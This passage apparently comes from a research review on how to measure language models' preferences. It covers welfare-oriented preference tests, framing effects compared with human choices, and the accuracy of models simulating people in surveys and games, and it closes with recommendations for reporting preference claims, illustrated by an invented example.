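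Research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account, also uses preference tests. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on several Claude models include tests of which tasks the model chooses. Tagliabue (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with where they went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to discuss. The models' statements and choices often agreed, though more closely in some models than in others, and changes to the prompts altered the answers. Tagliabue is unsure whether the method measures welfare. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

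### People's preferences move too

Framing also changes human choices, so sensitivity to framing isn't enough to show that a model has no preferences. Horton and colleagues used language models to repeat a classic study in which people favour whichever budget the question presents as the status quo. Some models had a strong status quo bias, and others had almost none.

Changes to a prompt often shift models' choices in the same direction as people's, but by a different amount. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how often models pick a premium product. Every model picked it more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat raised premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card raised them by only 36%, although similar changes substantially affect people's choices. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior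 with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), calling a public goods game "Teamwork" or "Taxation" shifted contributions in the same direction as in people, but the shift may have been too large.

The comparison with people is limited in two ways. First, the frames that change people's choices usually suggest something about the situation, such as what others will do or what is normal. Bullet points and option labels don't, yet they can change a model's choices more than the name of a game typically changes people's. Second, researchers can study people's lives outside the experiment. An actor who plays a miser on stage still has the same friends, debts and habits after the show. The nearest equivalent for a model is its behaviour as an assistant across many ordinary tasks, which few studies of games have measured.

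### From a model's choices to people's

Researchers who use models to simulate people can ignore most of this debate, but they need human data to check the simulations against. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison across 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 but were systematically too large. In a separate set of 11 behavioural economics experiments, simulations reproduced only about half of the overall effects.

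Results from games are less encouraging. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews comparisons between models and people, including one where GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. It concludes that models differ from people in a consistent direction, in that they are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. But cooperating more in a prisoner's dilemma means moving away from the equilibrium, so this conclusion is no help in predicting whether a new model will cooperate more or less than people do.

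A model can also match a human average without behaving as people do. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Phi, one of their five small models, cooperated less with a fixed partner (28.0%) than when partners changed (50.0%). Phi's 28.0% is close to the human 28.5%, but the two rates come from different conditions. The size of the reversal is uncertain because each model seems to have played only one 100-round game per condition, and the simulated partner in the changing-partner condition had no memory.

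Predicting individuals is harder still. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, gave three models detailed descriptions of 522 real Koreans and asked what each person would pay for a concert and an exhibition. The models got every answer right for fewer than 5% of the people. The researchers describe the models' predictions of group tendencies as reasonable. But when the models relied on their own earlier answers, they correctly identified whether a personal characteristic raised or lowered what people would pay only 55–66% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

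Horton and colleagues accept that firm conclusions about people require a human sample, and they recommend a method that supplements that sample with simulations. Suppose 200 people cooperate 45% of the time, but the model predicts 60% for them, which is 15 points too high. If it predicts 58% for 10,000 other people from the same population, subtracting those 15 points gives a corrected estimate of 43%. This correction keeps a biased model from skewing the estimated average, but the method works well only when the model's predictions follow the differences between people.

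### What a preference claim should report

A defensible claim about a model's preferences would include:

- **The range of choices over many prompts.** The report should give the lowest and highest rates across equivalent wordings, layouts, labels and option orders as well as the average, in the spirit of the robustness audits that Ye and colleagues propose.
- **The default.** The main result should come from prompts with no persona and no instruction to maximise anything. Results with personas belong beside it, as a measure of how easily a role replaces the default.
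- **Checks of consistency.** The same weights should predict choices in several games, including ones where the famous answer is wrong. Cooperation should fall as its cost rises, and the model should be able to say that it has no preference.
- **Behaviour in realistic tasks.** The preference should predict what the model does when nobody is asking about it, preferably when acting on it has a cost.

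The following example of such a report is invented. One version of an assistant, given no persona or stated goal, gives up points to help the other player in 60–75% of final rounds, across 20 wordings and three games. It helps less often when helping means giving up more points, and the order of the options makes no difference. While working as a coding agent, it interrupts its own work to fix another agent's problem in 40% of runs, compared with 10% when the interruption would help nobody. If the two rates for the coding agent had been the same, the researchers should have limited their claim to games.
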